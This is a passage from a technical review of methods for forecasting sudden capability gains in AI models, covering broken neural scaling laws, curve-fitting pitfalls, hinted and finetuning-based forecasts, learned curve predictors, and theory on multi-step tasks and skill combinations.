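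BNSL gave the best predictions on 50 of 72 image-classification tests. The formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues came second, with 10. On language tasks, BNSL was best on 15 of 20, and no other formula was best on more than two. On one test with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the typical error was about 0.7 percent for BNSL, 3 percent for the formula of Alabdulmohsin and colleagues and 14 percent for a plain power law. But on one test with Caltech101, a smaller image collection, BNSL's typical error was 24 percent, against 13 percent for the plain power law.

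These results are good evidence that BNSL is useful for forecasting, since extra constants don't automatically help a formula predict data outside the fit. However, the results for the four older formulas came from Alabdulmohsin and colleagues, so differences in fitting procedure could explain part of the gap. The benchmark also plots results against the amount of training data, and all ten of its BIG-Bench tests use a model with 262 million parameters, so they don't show whether BNSL can predict a sharp rise as models get larger.

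Results with model size on the horizontal axis are more limited. GPT-3 came in eight sizes, and Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to the seven smaller ones to predict the largest, which has more than ten times as many parameters as the next largest. They show several tasks on which this worked. On many others, they say, chance differences between training runs were so large that an accurate forecast would need considerably more than seven points. Even with a single break, BNSL has six constants, so seven points provide very little check on the fit.

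### A break that shows up too late

In another experiment, Caballero and colleagues trained one-layer transformers to add four-digit numbers. The training sets contained between 144 and 1,008 examples, and each point on the curve is an average over more than 1,000 seeds. The curve changes to a much steeper power law at a break near 415 examples. BNSL predicted the rest of the curve accurately, but only when the fit included training sets of at least 720 examples, 1.7 times the size at the break, when the steep improvement was already under way.

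To find out how much of this delay came from noise, they treated the fitted BNSL as the true curve and calculated noise-free points from it. Even in this best case, where the formula is exactly right, the fit needed points up to at least 415 examples. Training more seeds could therefore bring the required size down towards the break but, in this simulation, not clearly below it.

Exact values from any stretch of such a curve determine the rest in principle, but a sharp break barely changes the curve at smaller scales. Suppose the slope increases by 3 at a break with f = 0.1. At half the scale of the break, the break lowers y by about 0.03 percent, and at a quarter, by about 0.00003 percent. Ordinary curve-fitting software cannot reliably recover a break from differences that small, let alone from noisy training runs.

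The same applies to any later break. Caballero and colleagues know of no method that could extrapolate past a sharp break far beyond the largest run, even when the curve has already passed one break and follows its new slope closely. They also found that points from before a sharp break often don't improve the forecast. One exception is a curve with only one point after its last break, where the earlier points are essential because a single point cannot determine a slope.

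### Several kinds of scale at once

BNSL describes how performance changes with one quantity, but developers usually change several at once. *Unified Neural Scaling Laws* extends BNSL to combinations of model size, training data, training steps and settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. The extended formula, UNSL, has a separate part for overfitting, which occurs when a model sees the same examples too often and gets worse on new ones.

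UNSL gave the best predictions on 14 of 23 image tests (61 percent) and 8 of 9 language tests (89 percent). The other formulas tested included the one from DeepMind's Chinchilla work, which is a constant plus one power law in parameters and another in training data. Caballero and colleagues also tested three simplified versions of UNSL. The simplest, a version of BNSL for several quantities, was best on two of the image tests and none of the language tests. With enough breaks, all three can approximate the same curves as UNSL, so UNSL's better results probably come from its structure, which specifies, for example, that overfitting adds to the error.

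That structure requires many constants. The Chinchilla formula has five, while the full UNSL formula, counted from its definition, has 19 with two inputs, no breaks and no separate term for settings such as the learning rate. With three inputs, one such term and one break in each part that combines the inputs, it has 67. Many fits use fewer, because the part for overfitting drops out if the model sees each training example only once. Even so, Caballero and colleagues ran the fitting program from 20 random starting points, for 20,000 steps each, and used a penalty to keep the exponents small. Seven models trained on 20 tokens per parameter, like those of Hu and colleagues, would not provide enough information for a fit of this kind.

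Caballero and colleagues tested BNSL on a curve that speeds up, taken from a puzzle called sparse parity. A small network receives 40 binary digits and must report whether a particular set of four contains an odd or even number of ones. It makes no visible progress for the first few hundred training steps and then improves. When Caballero and colleagues fixed the sharpness f at 1, as in the shifted power law, the formula fitted part of the data poorly, and letting f vary solved the problem. Fitting at least some curves therefore requires the variable sharpness that BNSL adds. Like BNSL, UNSL predicts what happens after a break only if the fit includes points close to the break.

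### The same data can give different laws

A fitted curve depends on many choices besides its formula. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed 51 papers on scaling laws, 45 of which report a law with numbers. Only 28 describe how they fitted the curve, and 19 provide their analysis code. To see how much these choices matter, Li and colleagues fitted the Chinchilla formula repeatedly to three collections of training runs, changing one choice at a time.

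The starting values affected which law the fit produced. A fitting program begins with a guess for each constant and adjusts the guesses until the error stops falling, so it can stop at a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall. One of the collections was a reconstruction of 245 runs from the original Chinchilla work. On these data, starting from the published constants gave almost exactly the published law, but trying 4,500 different starting points found another law with a lower error.

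Li and colleagues also tested the method Caballero and colleagues used for BNSL, which evaluates a grid of starting points and adjusts only the best one. On a second collection, this method produced a law that differed from those of the other four methods, which were very similar. On a third, it came closest to the published Chinchilla law. No method was consistently closest to that law. The constants from a single fit may depend on where the program started.

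Leaving out models above about 100 million parameters also greatly changed the predicted best ratio of training data to parameters. In one collection, excluding the embedding table from the parameter count, as Hu and colleagues do, had a large effect on the ratio too.

Researchers also have to choose how heavily to weigh errors in small values relative to errors in large ones. Many take logarithms and fit a straight line, but Li and colleagues advise against this because it exaggerates errors in small values. Caballero and colleagues fitted BNSL to log(y + 1) but judged its predictions by log y. If a predicted error rate is one percentage point too high, the miss counts about 20 times as much under log y when the true rate is 2 percent as when it is 50 percent, but only 1.5 times as much under log(y + 1).

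All of these tests used a smooth law with five constants. Fits with sharp breaks are probably at least as sensitive, because the program also has to locate the breaks. Before reporting that a curve accelerates, researchers should therefore check that the bend remains when they change the starting values, weigh the errors differently, or leave out the smallest or largest model.

### A close fit does not identify the mechanism

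Even a very close fit may not show why a curve has its shape. *EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research group, measures how AI agents improve while working on a task for at least 12 hours. Its 134 tasks include software engineering, scientific data analysis and games. The curves plot improvement against working time instead of model size, but the candidate formulas are the same.

The group averaged each agent's best score so far across all the tasks and fitted the averages with a logistic curve in log time, multiplied by a ceiling. The curve explained at least 99.7 percent of the variation for each of the five models tested. On a 0-to-100 scale, its typical error was 0.390 points, compared with 0.398 for a curve based on the normal distribution, 0.402 for a Gompertz curve and 0.404 for a Weibull curve. Even a straight line in log time had a typical error of only 0.717 points.

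The Gompertz curve is the same formula as the task scaling law. It is written Smax × exp(−exp(−c(ln t − x0))), which simplifies to Smax × exp(−kt^(−c)), where k is a constant. When F is calculated from the score divided by the ceiling Smax, the Gompertz curve becomes a straight line, while the logistic curve accelerates. Their errors differ by 0.012 points out of 100, so these data are not enough to determine whether there is any acceleration.

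The Seed group prefers the logistic curve because it follows from a proposed mechanism. In their model, a task consists of many small units of score, and each unit that an agent has obtained helps it obtain others. A working program makes it easier to find the next bug, for example. If x is the share of units obtained so far, progress depends on both the units that can help and the units still missing:

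dx/d log t = βx(1 − x)

The solution is the logistic curve, but the same curve can arise without any unit helping another. If an agent completes each task in a single jump, and the logarithms of the completion times follow a logistic distribution, the average score follows exactly the same curve. In *EdgeBench*, scores on individual tasks often stay flat and then jump, and the smooth curve appears only in the average.

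A different experiment in *EdgeBench* provides better evidence that agents build on their earlier progress. On 17 tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 worked either for 12 hours without interruption or in six two-hour attempts that each started from scratch. The continuous runs scored 43.0 on average, while the best of the six attempts scored 36.1. This result is not evidence for the specific equation, however.

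Formulas that agree over the middle of a curve can differ greatly at its lower end. The table compares a logistic curve with a task scaling law that meets it at a pass rate of 50 percent and has the same slope there (β = 1 and α = 0.72).

| Scale relative to the 50 percent point | Logistic curve | Task scaling law |
|---|---|---|
| 1/100 | 0.99% | 0.0000005% |
| 1/10 | 9.1% | 2.6% |
| 1/2 | 33% | 32% |
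| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 67% | 66% |
| 10 | 91% | 88% |

The logistic curve and the task scaling law differ by at most about 1.5 percentage points between half and twice the midpoint scale, which is less than the chance variation on a test of 100 questions. At a hundredth of the midpoint scale, the logistic curve predicts one success in about 100 attempts, while the task scaling law predicts one in about 200 million. Measuring very low pass rates, as PassUntil does, can therefore distinguish the two formulas far more clearly than adding points near the midpoint.

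## Forecasting a sharp rise from models that still fail

Models that score close to zero show almost no trend for a fitted curve to extend. Suppose a model trained with 10^19 FLOP scores 1.0 percent on a test, and one trained with 10^20 FLOP scores 1.5 percent. A logistic curve through these points predicts 5 percent at 10^23 FLOP. If the scores had been 0.5 and 2.0 percent, the curve would predict 58 percent, although each score changed by only half a percentage point.

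Drawing more samples, as PassUntil does, would measure such scores more precisely, but a low score may have little to do with the skill being tested. *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) reports that always giving the most common answer from GSM8K's training set scores 2.6 percent on its test questions. A rise from 0.5 to 2 percent could therefore come entirely from the larger model learning which numbers are plausible answers.

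### How often a simple law holds

Forecasts can also fail on tasks where the scores do move. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from earlier experiments by Samir Gadre and colleagues. They checked whether the score y follows a simple function of x, the model's loss on text held out from training:

y = a × exp(cx) + b

Scores on 18 of the tasks (39 percent) followed this law closely. Lourie and colleagues sorted the other 28 tasks into five groups: those where scores fell as the loss improved, changed direction, showed no trend, improved but were very noisy, or improved along an S-shaped curve that is hard to extrapolate. Only the S-shaped group resembles a sharp rise, so the 61 percent of tasks that did not follow the law closely is not an estimate of how common emergence is. Lourie and colleagues also state no numerical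 cutoff for a close fit.

The trend can depend on which held-out text is used to measure the loss. Gadre and colleagues trained some models on C4, a collection of web pages, and others on RedPajama, a broader mixture. On CoQA, a test of questions asked in conversation, the RedPajama models score higher than C4 models with the same loss if the loss is measured on C4 text, but lower if it is measured on computer code.

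Ten of the tasks were also tested on a 2025 collection of models by Ian Magnusson and colleagues, so results can be compared between laboratories. Performance on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, changes direction in the older results but follows a clean scaling law in the newer ones. The two versions of the test differ in details such as the number of answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the newer results show no trend because those models cover too narrow a range of losses. Some of the irregular tasks may therefore look regular in a better experiment, and Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

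This is compatible with the accurate forecasts of Krajewski and colleagues, because a simple law can hold within one controlled family of models and break down when the data, the test format or the range of models changes. But they left models that score near chance out of their fits, and those are the only models available before a sharp rise.

### Finetuning small models past the threshold

Snell and colleagues used only models that still failed. Their method relies on finetuning, which means continuing a model's training on examples of one task. Finetuned models also score near chance up to some level of general ability and then improve, but the improvement begins in weaker models, and more finetuning data moves it further in that direction. The method works as follows:

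1. Take checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in its training, and record the loss of each.
2. Finetune each checkpoint on different amounts of task data.
3. For each amount of data, find the loss at which scores begin to rise.
4. Fit a curve to how this point moves with the amount of data, and extend it down to the few examples in an ordinary prompt.

Snell and colleagues describe the scores by a flat line that turns upward at a loss of E:

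score = A × max(E − L, 0) + B

The turning point depends on D, the number of finetuning examples, with fitted constants k, q and r:

E = k(log D)^q + r

Snell and colleagues tested the method on OpenLLaMA, a family of open models. They fitted it to checkpoints of the 3-billion-parameter model and used checkpoints of the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models to find where scores actually began to rise. The predicted loss at which the rise began was within 0.1 of the true value on all four tasks. They then removed the later checkpoints from the fit to see how far ahead the method works. They could still predict the rise on MMLU from models with 4.3 times less training compute than the first model past the threshold. The factor was 3.9 on GSM8K, 2.3 on CoLA (a test of whether sentences are grammatical) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

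A 0.1 error in loss can mean a large error in model size. In a separate trial, Snell and colleagues applied the method to Meta's LLaMA 2 models and APPS, a set of hard programming problems of which even the 70-billion-parameter model solved only 0.16 percent. They predicted the rise at a loss 0.15 below that model's, which they converted to about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. If a gap of 0.15 corresponds to 4.6 times the parameters, a gap of 0.1 corresponds to a factor of roughly two or three. Nobody can check the forecast because Meta never trained a LLaMA 2 model of that size.

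The GSM8K result needs a caveat too, because three of the 3-billion-parameter checkpoints were already slightly past the turning point, though they scored under 3 percent. Snell and colleagues report that the forecast still works without these checkpoints. The researchers do not know why finetuning moves the threshold. Finetuning may speed up a change inside the model that further pretraining would have produced anyway, or it may bring out an ability the model already has.

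### Giving the models hints

van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, leave the parameters alone and make the test easier. They vary the amount of help, called the hint level H, and H = 0 is the original test. There are three kinds of help:

- **Truncation.** The prompt includes the first part of a correct solution, and H is the fraction shown.
- **Masking.** The prompt includes the whole solution with a random share of the words hidden, and H is the fraction left visible.
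- **Logit mixing.** A stronger model, the teacher, helps to choose each token. Logits are the raw scores that a model gives to possible next tokens before it converts them to probabilities. The method adds H times the teacher's logits to those of the model under test, so the teacher's influence grows with H.

For truncation and masking, van Adrichem and colleagues removed the final answer from the solutions, since a model could otherwise just copy it.

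Most of the detailed results come from Delphi, a series of open models that the Marin research team trained with one recipe, using between 3 × 10^18 and 10^23 FLOP. Without hints, scores on GSM8K stay near the floor until 10^22 FLOP. With half the words of the solution visible, every model from 9 × 10^18 FLOP upwards scores above 7 percent. Scores rise smoothly with the hint level, and larger models generally score higher than smaller ones.

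#### One curve for compute and hints

van Adrichem and colleagues fit all the scores at once with a formula they call the floored sigmoid (a sigmoid is an S-shaped curve). With Q for accuracy and C for compute, it is:

Q = max(Q0, B + (A − B) × σ(β1 log C + β2H + β3)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The six fitted constants are Q0, A, B and the three βs. The score stays at the floor Q0 until the S-shaped part exceeds it, then rises towards the ceiling A. B is the lower end of the S-shaped part. The ratio of β2 to β1 converts between hints and compute.

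Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that a model trained with 10^19 FLOP needs half the solution as a hint to score 10 percent, and a model trained with 10^20 FLOP needs only 40 percent of it. The exchange rate is then a tenth of the solution for each tenfold increase in compute. If this rate holds, a model trained with 10^24 FLOP will score 10 percent with no hint, even though neither of the two fitted models can solve anything without one. The forecast depends on the exchange rate staying constant, but in the Delphi data it is only approximately constant, with the largest departures near the floor.

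Logit mixing gave the best results on Delphi. The teacher was Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the full solution in its prompt. The formula used only models trained with up to 10^20 FLOP and forecast the 10^23 FLOP model's score of 25.9 percent to within 3 percentage points. A logistic curve fitted to the same models' unhinted scores gave a forecast 13 points too low, and adding models of up to 10^22 FLOP to the fit only reduced the error to 12 points.

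These numbers come from the abstract of *Hinted Scaling Laws*, but the caption of its opening figure says that the standard curve overshoots. Both are correct, because the curve in the figure uses only the three smallest models, which had about 5,600 times less compute than the largest. All the Delphi models below 10^22 FLOP score between 0.5 and 2 percent without hints. Such scores do little to restrict a logistic curve, as the example at the start of this section shows, so adding a few more of these models to the fit can change a forecast from much too high to much too low.

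#### How far to trust the forecasts

van Adrichem and colleagues repeated the logit-mixing forecast with nine different sets of smaller models. The average error was 3.3 points and the largest 6.6. These are nine forecasts of the same model, trained with a single seed, so they count as one success rather than nine. The researchers also chose the formula after looking at results from the whole series, including the largest model.

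The forecasts' accuracy depended heavily on chance differences between training runs. The forecasts average three seeds at every amount of compute below 10^23 FLOP, and using only one seed at each raises the average error from 3.3 to 10.2 points. For a series with one model per size, errors are likely to be closer to 10.2 points.

Truncation and masking do not need a teacher, so van Adrichem and colleagues could test them on more models. They averaged the two forecasts and compared the result with the standard logistic curve on Delphi and on several families of finished chat models. They tested the chat models on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Across all the families, hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for the standard curve. In one case, the standard curve predicted almost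 100 percent for a model that scored 12 percent, while the hinted forecast was off by 3 points.

The gap between 4.3 and 21 is partly due to the weakness of the standard curve, which has only two constants and always ends at 100 percent. On Delphi, the average also benefits from errors that cancel, because beyond ten times the compute, masking alone gives forecasts that are much too low and truncation alone gives forecasts that are much too high. Another problem is that the chat models may differ in more than size, since their developers did not design them as a scaling series.

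The formula also assumes an S-shaped (logistic) curve, which already counts as accelerated emergence, so a successful forecast is not an independent test of acceleration. Such a test would require also fitting the hinted scores with the task scaling law and comparing the two fits.

#### Hints that do not help

Making a test easier is not enough to forecast a sharp rise. In a control experiment, van Adrichem and colleagues replaced a model's answer with the correct one with probability H. Accuracy becomes H + (1 − H)Q, where Q is the unhinted accuracy. All models that score zero without hints then score exactly H, so the new scores don't show which of them is closer to succeeding, and the forecasts were very poor.

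They also treated extra attempts as a hint and fitted the formula to pass@k. This usually beat the standard curve but did worse than the average of truncation and masking. On a single question, pass@k is a fixed function of the single-attempt pass rate, so it cannot add information about the model. Any gain must come from the spread of difficulty across questions or from the larger number of samples.

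Even a good hint can make smaller models outscore larger ones, as logit mixing did for some Qwen2.5 chat models at intermediate hint levels. The small models were less confident in their own tokens, so the teacher's tokens replaced them more often. At H = 1, when the two models' top tokens differed, the teacher's token ranked first after mixing 51 percent of the time with a 0.5-billion-parameter model and 37 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. Rescaling the teacher's logits largely corrected the order.

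Truncation did better in a direct test of whether hints preserve the ranking of models. Van Adrichem and colleagues took seven models that scored between 0.06 and 0.81 percent on AIME and established their true order with 4,096 attempts per problem. A ranking from one hinted attempt per problem was about as accurate as one from five unhinted attempts. The ranking became much less accurate when every model saw the entire solution, presumably because finishing a complete solution takes little of the original skill.

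#### Going through the loss instead

Forecasters can also work around zero scores by predicting loss, which keeps improving while the scores stay flat. According to the model card for Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the smaller Delphi models, the team predicted the final loss of the largest run to within 0.2 percent, using 300 times less compute than that run. Marin registered this forecast in advance. To forecast test scores, the team uses the two-stage method and fits the step from loss to accuracy on other developers' models.

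van Adrichem and colleagues tried the two steps with Delphi models alone. The forecast was close to a flat line at zero and missed by 16 to 24 points, because the second step has to fit the same near-zero scores as before. Adding eleven outside models that had already passed the threshold gave a good curve for the second step, but small errors in the predicted loss still caused large errors in accuracy. The 10^23 FLOP model lies near the steepest part of that curve. A developer training a model stronger than any public one would also have no outside models to use.

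### Learning the curves from other training runs

Fitting a formula means choosing its shape in advance. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026) avoid this by training a small neural network, NeuNeu, to continue curves. (This is Michael Hu, who also worked with Lourie, not the Hu of the PassUntil research.) The network takes as input a model's test scores so far, the compute between them, and the probabilities that the model currently gives to the correct tokens in a 256,000-token text. It outputs a median forecast and a range for a later point in the run.

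NeuNeu was trained on data from 144 training runs, covering six model sizes from 90 million to 1 billion parameters and 24 training datasets. Each run had scores on 66 multiple-choice and other classification tasks. Given the scores from the first 20 percent of a new run, NeuNeu predicted the rest with an average error of 1.99 percentage points. A logistic curve that converts loss into accuracy had an average error of 3.56 points, even though it was given the true future loss. The new runs included models with up to 12 billion parameters and one that was not a standard transformer. NeuNeu also had a lower error than a Broken Neural Scaling Law on nine of the ten main benchmarks.

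Two features of the experiment limit what it shows about sharp rises. First, most of the 66 tasks appear to be the 57 separate subjects of MMLU, since weighting the reported errors that way reproduces both averages. Second, scores on many of these tasks seem to vary little, which makes small errors easier to achieve. With the same weights, always predicting a task's average score from the training data would miss by about 4.1 points.

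The other limitation is that NeuNeu gained little from the token probabilities, the part of its input that could still contain a signal before a sharp rise, when earlier scores are flat. Hu, Pan and colleagues attribute only about 10 percent of its advantage over the logistic curve to the token probabilities, and about 90 percent to replacing the formula with a network that sees earlier scores. The probabilities might matter more on tasks with sharp rises, but nobody has yet tested NeuNeu separately on such tasks, or on tasks where the model has to write out an answer.

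### If larger models use a new mechanism

The methods differ greatly in what they require and in how far ahead they have worked:

| Method | Requirements | Longest successful forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Finetuning | Task examples to train on, and many checkpoints | 2 to 4 times the compute, depending on the task |
| Truncation and masking | A correct written solution to every question | Varies by family; on Delphi, either one alone is unreliable beyond 10 times |
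| Logit mixing | Solutions, several seeds, and a stronger teacher that uses the same tokens | About 1,000 times the compute, for one model |
| NeuNeu | Many earlier training runs, and the first fifth of the new one | 5 times the compute, within a single run |

All of these methods would have difficulty with a circuit that appears only above the tested range. Two families of models could give identical results up to 10^20 FLOP, with and without hints, even if only one of them goes on to develop a new circuit at 10^22 FLOP. A forecaster would have the same data for both families and would have to make the same forecast, so it would be wrong for at least one of them. A Broken Neural Scaling Law has the same difficulty with a sharp break beyond the largest run.

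Forecasting is more likely to work if the circuit already exists in small models but is too weak to affect their scores. Finetuning might strengthen it enough to raise the scores, which would explain why the threshold moves. But finetuning could also teach a small model a shortcut that larger models never use, and the predicted threshold would then be for the shortcut rather than the circuit.

Hints risk replacing the step that the new circuit performs. A student may be able to finish a proof after seeing its opening lines but have no idea how to begin one, and truncation measures the ability to finish. If larger models learn a new way to find the opening, the hinted scores of small models won't reflect it, and the forecast will probably be too low. If finding the opening stays hard for longer than finishing does, the forecast will be too high, as truncation's was on Delphi.

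NeuNeu could in principle predict a sharp rise if similar rises in its training data followed similar changes in token probabilities. Its training data has no such examples for a circuit that first appears in models far larger than 1 billion parameters, and its forecast ranges would not necessarily widen in that case. In the evaluation, those ranges contained 77.6 percent of the true scores, close to the intended 80 percent, but that figure applies to the kinds of runs and tasks that Hu, Pan and colleagues tested.

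## Tasks with many steps

One common explanation for sharp rises is that some tasks take many steps and one mistake spoils the answer. A model will almost always fail such a task until every step is reliable, and then its score will rise sharply, even without a new circuit. Wei and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues both discuss versions of this idea. Hu and colleagues checked whether it could explain accelerated emergence and proved that, under simple assumptions, having many steps bends F in the opposite direction.

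### Theorem 2

Suppose a task has n independent steps, and the success rate of each step follows the task scaling law with its own constants, so that −log Pi = ciN^(−αi). The model succeeds only if every step does, so the success rates multiply and their negative logarithms add:

F = log(c1N^(−α1) + c2N^(−α2) + … + cnN^(−αn))

The brackets contain a sum of power laws, which can only flatten on log-log axes because its local slope shrinks at a rate equal to the weighted variance of the exponents, where the weight wi is step i's share of the sum. F is therefore convex, which means sub-scaling growth, unless all the steps have the same exponent, which makes it straight. Hu and colleagues prove this with the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Their informal explanation is that the easy steps improve quickly and lift the score at first, but later the hardest step holds it back.

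### Sudden on a plot but slowing down

Take a task with two steps, one that improves slowly with scale and one that improves quickly. If r is the model's size relative to the smallest model, let

−ln P = 5r^(−0.1) + 5r^(−0.5)

| Relative size | Slow step succeeds | Fast step succeeds | Pass rate | F | Average local slope since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67% | 0.67% | 0.005% | 2.30 | |
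| 10 | 1.9% | 21% | 0.39% | 1.71 | 0.26 |
| 100 | 4.3% | 61% | 2.6% | 1.30 | 0.18 |
| 1,000 | 8.2% | 85% | 7.0% | 0.98 | 0.14 |

On a test of 100 questions, the expected scores are about 0, 0, 3 and 7. A plot would be flat at first and then climb, with the largest gain at the end, but the local slope falls by almost half. A straight line through the first two values of F would predict a pass rate of 18 percent for the largest model, more than twice the true figure.

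The popular explanation is therefore compatible with the theorem. Multiplying many success rates keeps the score near zero over a wide range of scales, so its eventual rise looks sudden on linear axes. But adding steps does not make the score rise faster than the task scaling law already allows.

Adding equally hard steps with the same exponent shifts the curve without making it steeper, just as adding tokens to an answer does. To keep the same pass rate on a task with n times as many steps, a model needs n^(1/α) times as many parameters. If α is 0.3, a task ten times as long requires about 2,150 times as many parameters.

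Hu and colleagues connect only one measurement to the theorem, and it is weak evidence. They suggest that the need for several steps may explain the slightly convex F on Reverse to Natural Content, one of their in-context learning tasks, but that curve lacks results for the smallest models.

### When the assumptions fail

**Independent steps.** The steps can depend on each other, as the tokens of an answer can, if each Pi is the success rate of step i after correct earlier steps. The theorem then holds if these rates follow the task scaling law. But multiplying the success rates of steps tested separately can give the wrong pass rate. Suppose a model misreads half the questions and gets both steps wrong on those, but gets both right on the rest. Each step succeeds half the time, so multiplying gives 25 percent, but the actual pass rate is 50 percent.

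**Steps that follow the law.** If the steps have local slopes si that change with scale, the slope s of the whole task changes as follows:

ds/d log N = Σ wi(dsi/d log N) − (Σ wisi² − s²)

The first term is the average acceleration of the steps, and the second is the variance of their slopes. A chain can therefore accelerate because its steps do, but combining the steps never adds acceleration. For example, F is concave for a chain of ten equally hard steps that each follow a logistic curve, and it is also concave for one of those steps alone. Explaining why a chain accelerates therefore requires explaining why the individual steps do.

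If a model notices every failed step and can retry it once, the local slope grows from α towards 2α, as with pass@2. On a ten-step task, raising the success rate of a single attempt at each step from 50 to 90 percent would raise the pass rate from 6 to 90 percent and the local slope from 1.6α to 1.9α. This is real acceleration, but it depends on the model catching nearly all its mistakes. If it catches only half of them, the slope never exceeds about 1.2α and returns to α as the steps become reliable. Larger models could also get better at noticing mistakes, which would add to the slope.

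The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, but a larger model might also find a shorter method. Replacing a 20-step method with a 5-step one lowers F by log 4, or 1.39, even if each step is no more reliable than before. If this happens partway along a scaling curve, F will steepen there because of the change of method, which the theorem does not cover.

### Combining concepts and skills

*Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* cites two 2023 papers for the view that good performance appears abruptly once a model has learned every subtask. Both deal with combinations of abilities, and neither predicts that F will accelerate with model size.

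In *Compositional Abilities Emerge Multiplicatively*, Okawa, Lubana and colleagues (2023) trained diffusion models, which create images by gradually removing noise, to draw circles and triangles that were red or blue and large or small. The models trained on four of the eight combinations and were tested on the other four. They learned the training combinations first, then those that differed from a training example in one property. The last combination, a small blue triangle, differed from every training example in at least two properties. The models suddenly learned to draw it after about 40 passes through the training data.

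Okawa and colleagues scored each image with three classifiers, which estimated the probabilities that its shape, colour and size were correct, and multiplied the results. When they combined the results additively instead, progress looked smooth. But the product can't be larger than its smallest factor, and the models learned colour last. Once shape and size were nearly always right, the product followed the curve for colour. Multiplication explains why the score stayed low until the models learned colour, but how abruptly it then rose depends on how they learned colour.

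They also give a simple formula. If a task needs n abilities, and a model has a probability p of learning each one at any training step, the probability that it has learned all of them after t steps is:

P = (1 − (1 − p)^t)^n

The table shows what this gives for p = 1 percent:

| Abilities needed | Steps until P is 10% | Steps until P is 50% | Steps until P is 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 69 | 229 |
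| 3 | 62 | 157 | 335 |
| 10 | 157 | 269 | 454 |

Okawa and colleagues describe learning as sharper when a task combines more abilities. That is true relative to the time already spent on training. With one ability, the 90 percent point takes 22 times as long to reach as the 10 percent point, but with ten abilities it takes only 2.9 times as long. But in absolute terms, the rise from 10 to 90 percent takes longer with ten abilities (about 296 steps) than with one (219).

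The number of abilities enters F only as a constant:

F = log n + log(−log(1 − (1 − p)^t))

F becomes steeper when plotted against log t, where t is training time, but this happens even with a single ability because of the learning curve that the formula assumes. Okawa and colleagues suggest that the same multiplication partly explains sudden gains from larger models, but their experiments follow models through training and do not vary their size. They also warn against applying the results directly to large models. When they repeated the experiment with photographs of faces, the pattern held only in part.

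*A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models* (Arora and Goyal, 2023) starts from the loss scaling law. It assumes that understanding a piece of text takes a random set of skills and can be tested with multiple-choice questions. A model's competence at a skill is the share of questions it answers correctly on texts that need that skill. Its competence at a combination of skills is the share it answers correctly on texts that need all of them. The paper also assumes that mistakes on these questions closely track the removable loss.

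The number of mistakes a model makes doesn't determine how well it has learned each skill, because all of the mistakes could involve the same few skills. Arora and Goyal use random graph theory to show that the mistakes can't be too concentrated, since texts mix skills at random. This gives guarantees such as "at least 80 percent of skills fail on at most 16 percent of their texts".

Their main result about combinations is that if the removable loss falls by a factor of k, combinations of k skills get the guarantee that single skills had before. If a tenfold increase in scale halves the removable loss, pairs of skills reach the old single-skill level after one such increase, groups of four after two, and groups of eight after three. With 10,000 skills there are about 10^32 possible groups of eight, far more than any training text could contain, so the model would be competent at most of these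 combinations without having seen them.

On a logarithmic axis, the guaranteed curve for combinations of skills is therefore the curve for single skills moved to the right, so it rises later without getting steeper. These guarantees are only lower bounds. Actual performance could be better by any amount, so the theory does not determine whether F is convex or concave. Arora and Goyal prefer the term "slow emergence" because performance on most tasks improves gradually with scale.

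### Measuring how long a chain a model can complete

Instead of fixing the number of steps and measuring the pass rate, researchers can fix the pass rate and measure the number of steps. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a formula for this. If every step succeeds independently with probability p and the model never corrects an error, the number of steps it can complete with probability s is approximately:

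H = ln s / ln p

For a success rate of one half, this gives:

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed half the time | Pass rate on a 100-step task | F for a single step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 | 0.003% | −2.25 |
| 99% | 69 | 37% | −4.60 |
| 99.5% | 138 | 61% | −5.30 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 90% | −6.91 |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99 to 99.9 percent looks negligible on a test of single steps, but it makes the chain of steps that a model can complete half the time ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore argue that short tests can make progress seem to slow down when it hasn't. Per-step accuracy has to rise from 50 percent to 71, 84, 92 and 96 percent for the chain to grow from 1 step to 2, 4, 8 and 16, so each doubling takes a smaller gain than the last.

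The formula for chain length has no special threshold at about 80 percent accuracy, where sharp growth is said to begin. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length at any fairly high accuracy. Raising accuracy from 80 to 90 percent increases the length from 3.1 to 6.6 steps, and raising it from 99 to 99.5 percent also roughly doubles the length.

Chain length is also closely related to F. For s = 0.5, the formula can be written as:

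log H = log(ln 2) − F

Here F is the value for a single step. If each step follows the task scaling law, H is proportional to N^α. With α at 0.3, every tenfold increase in parameters doubles the chain length, while F stays a straight line. The same models would show shrinking gains in per-step accuracy, a sudden rise on a 100-step task, and chain length growing exponentially with each tenfold increase in size. None of these would be acceleration against the baseline. Chain length grows faster than the baseline only if log H curves upwards when plotted against log N.

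### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues also measured how long real models last on a task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contained a dictionary that paired common words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. They tested four Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters and three Gemma3 models with 4 to 27 billion.

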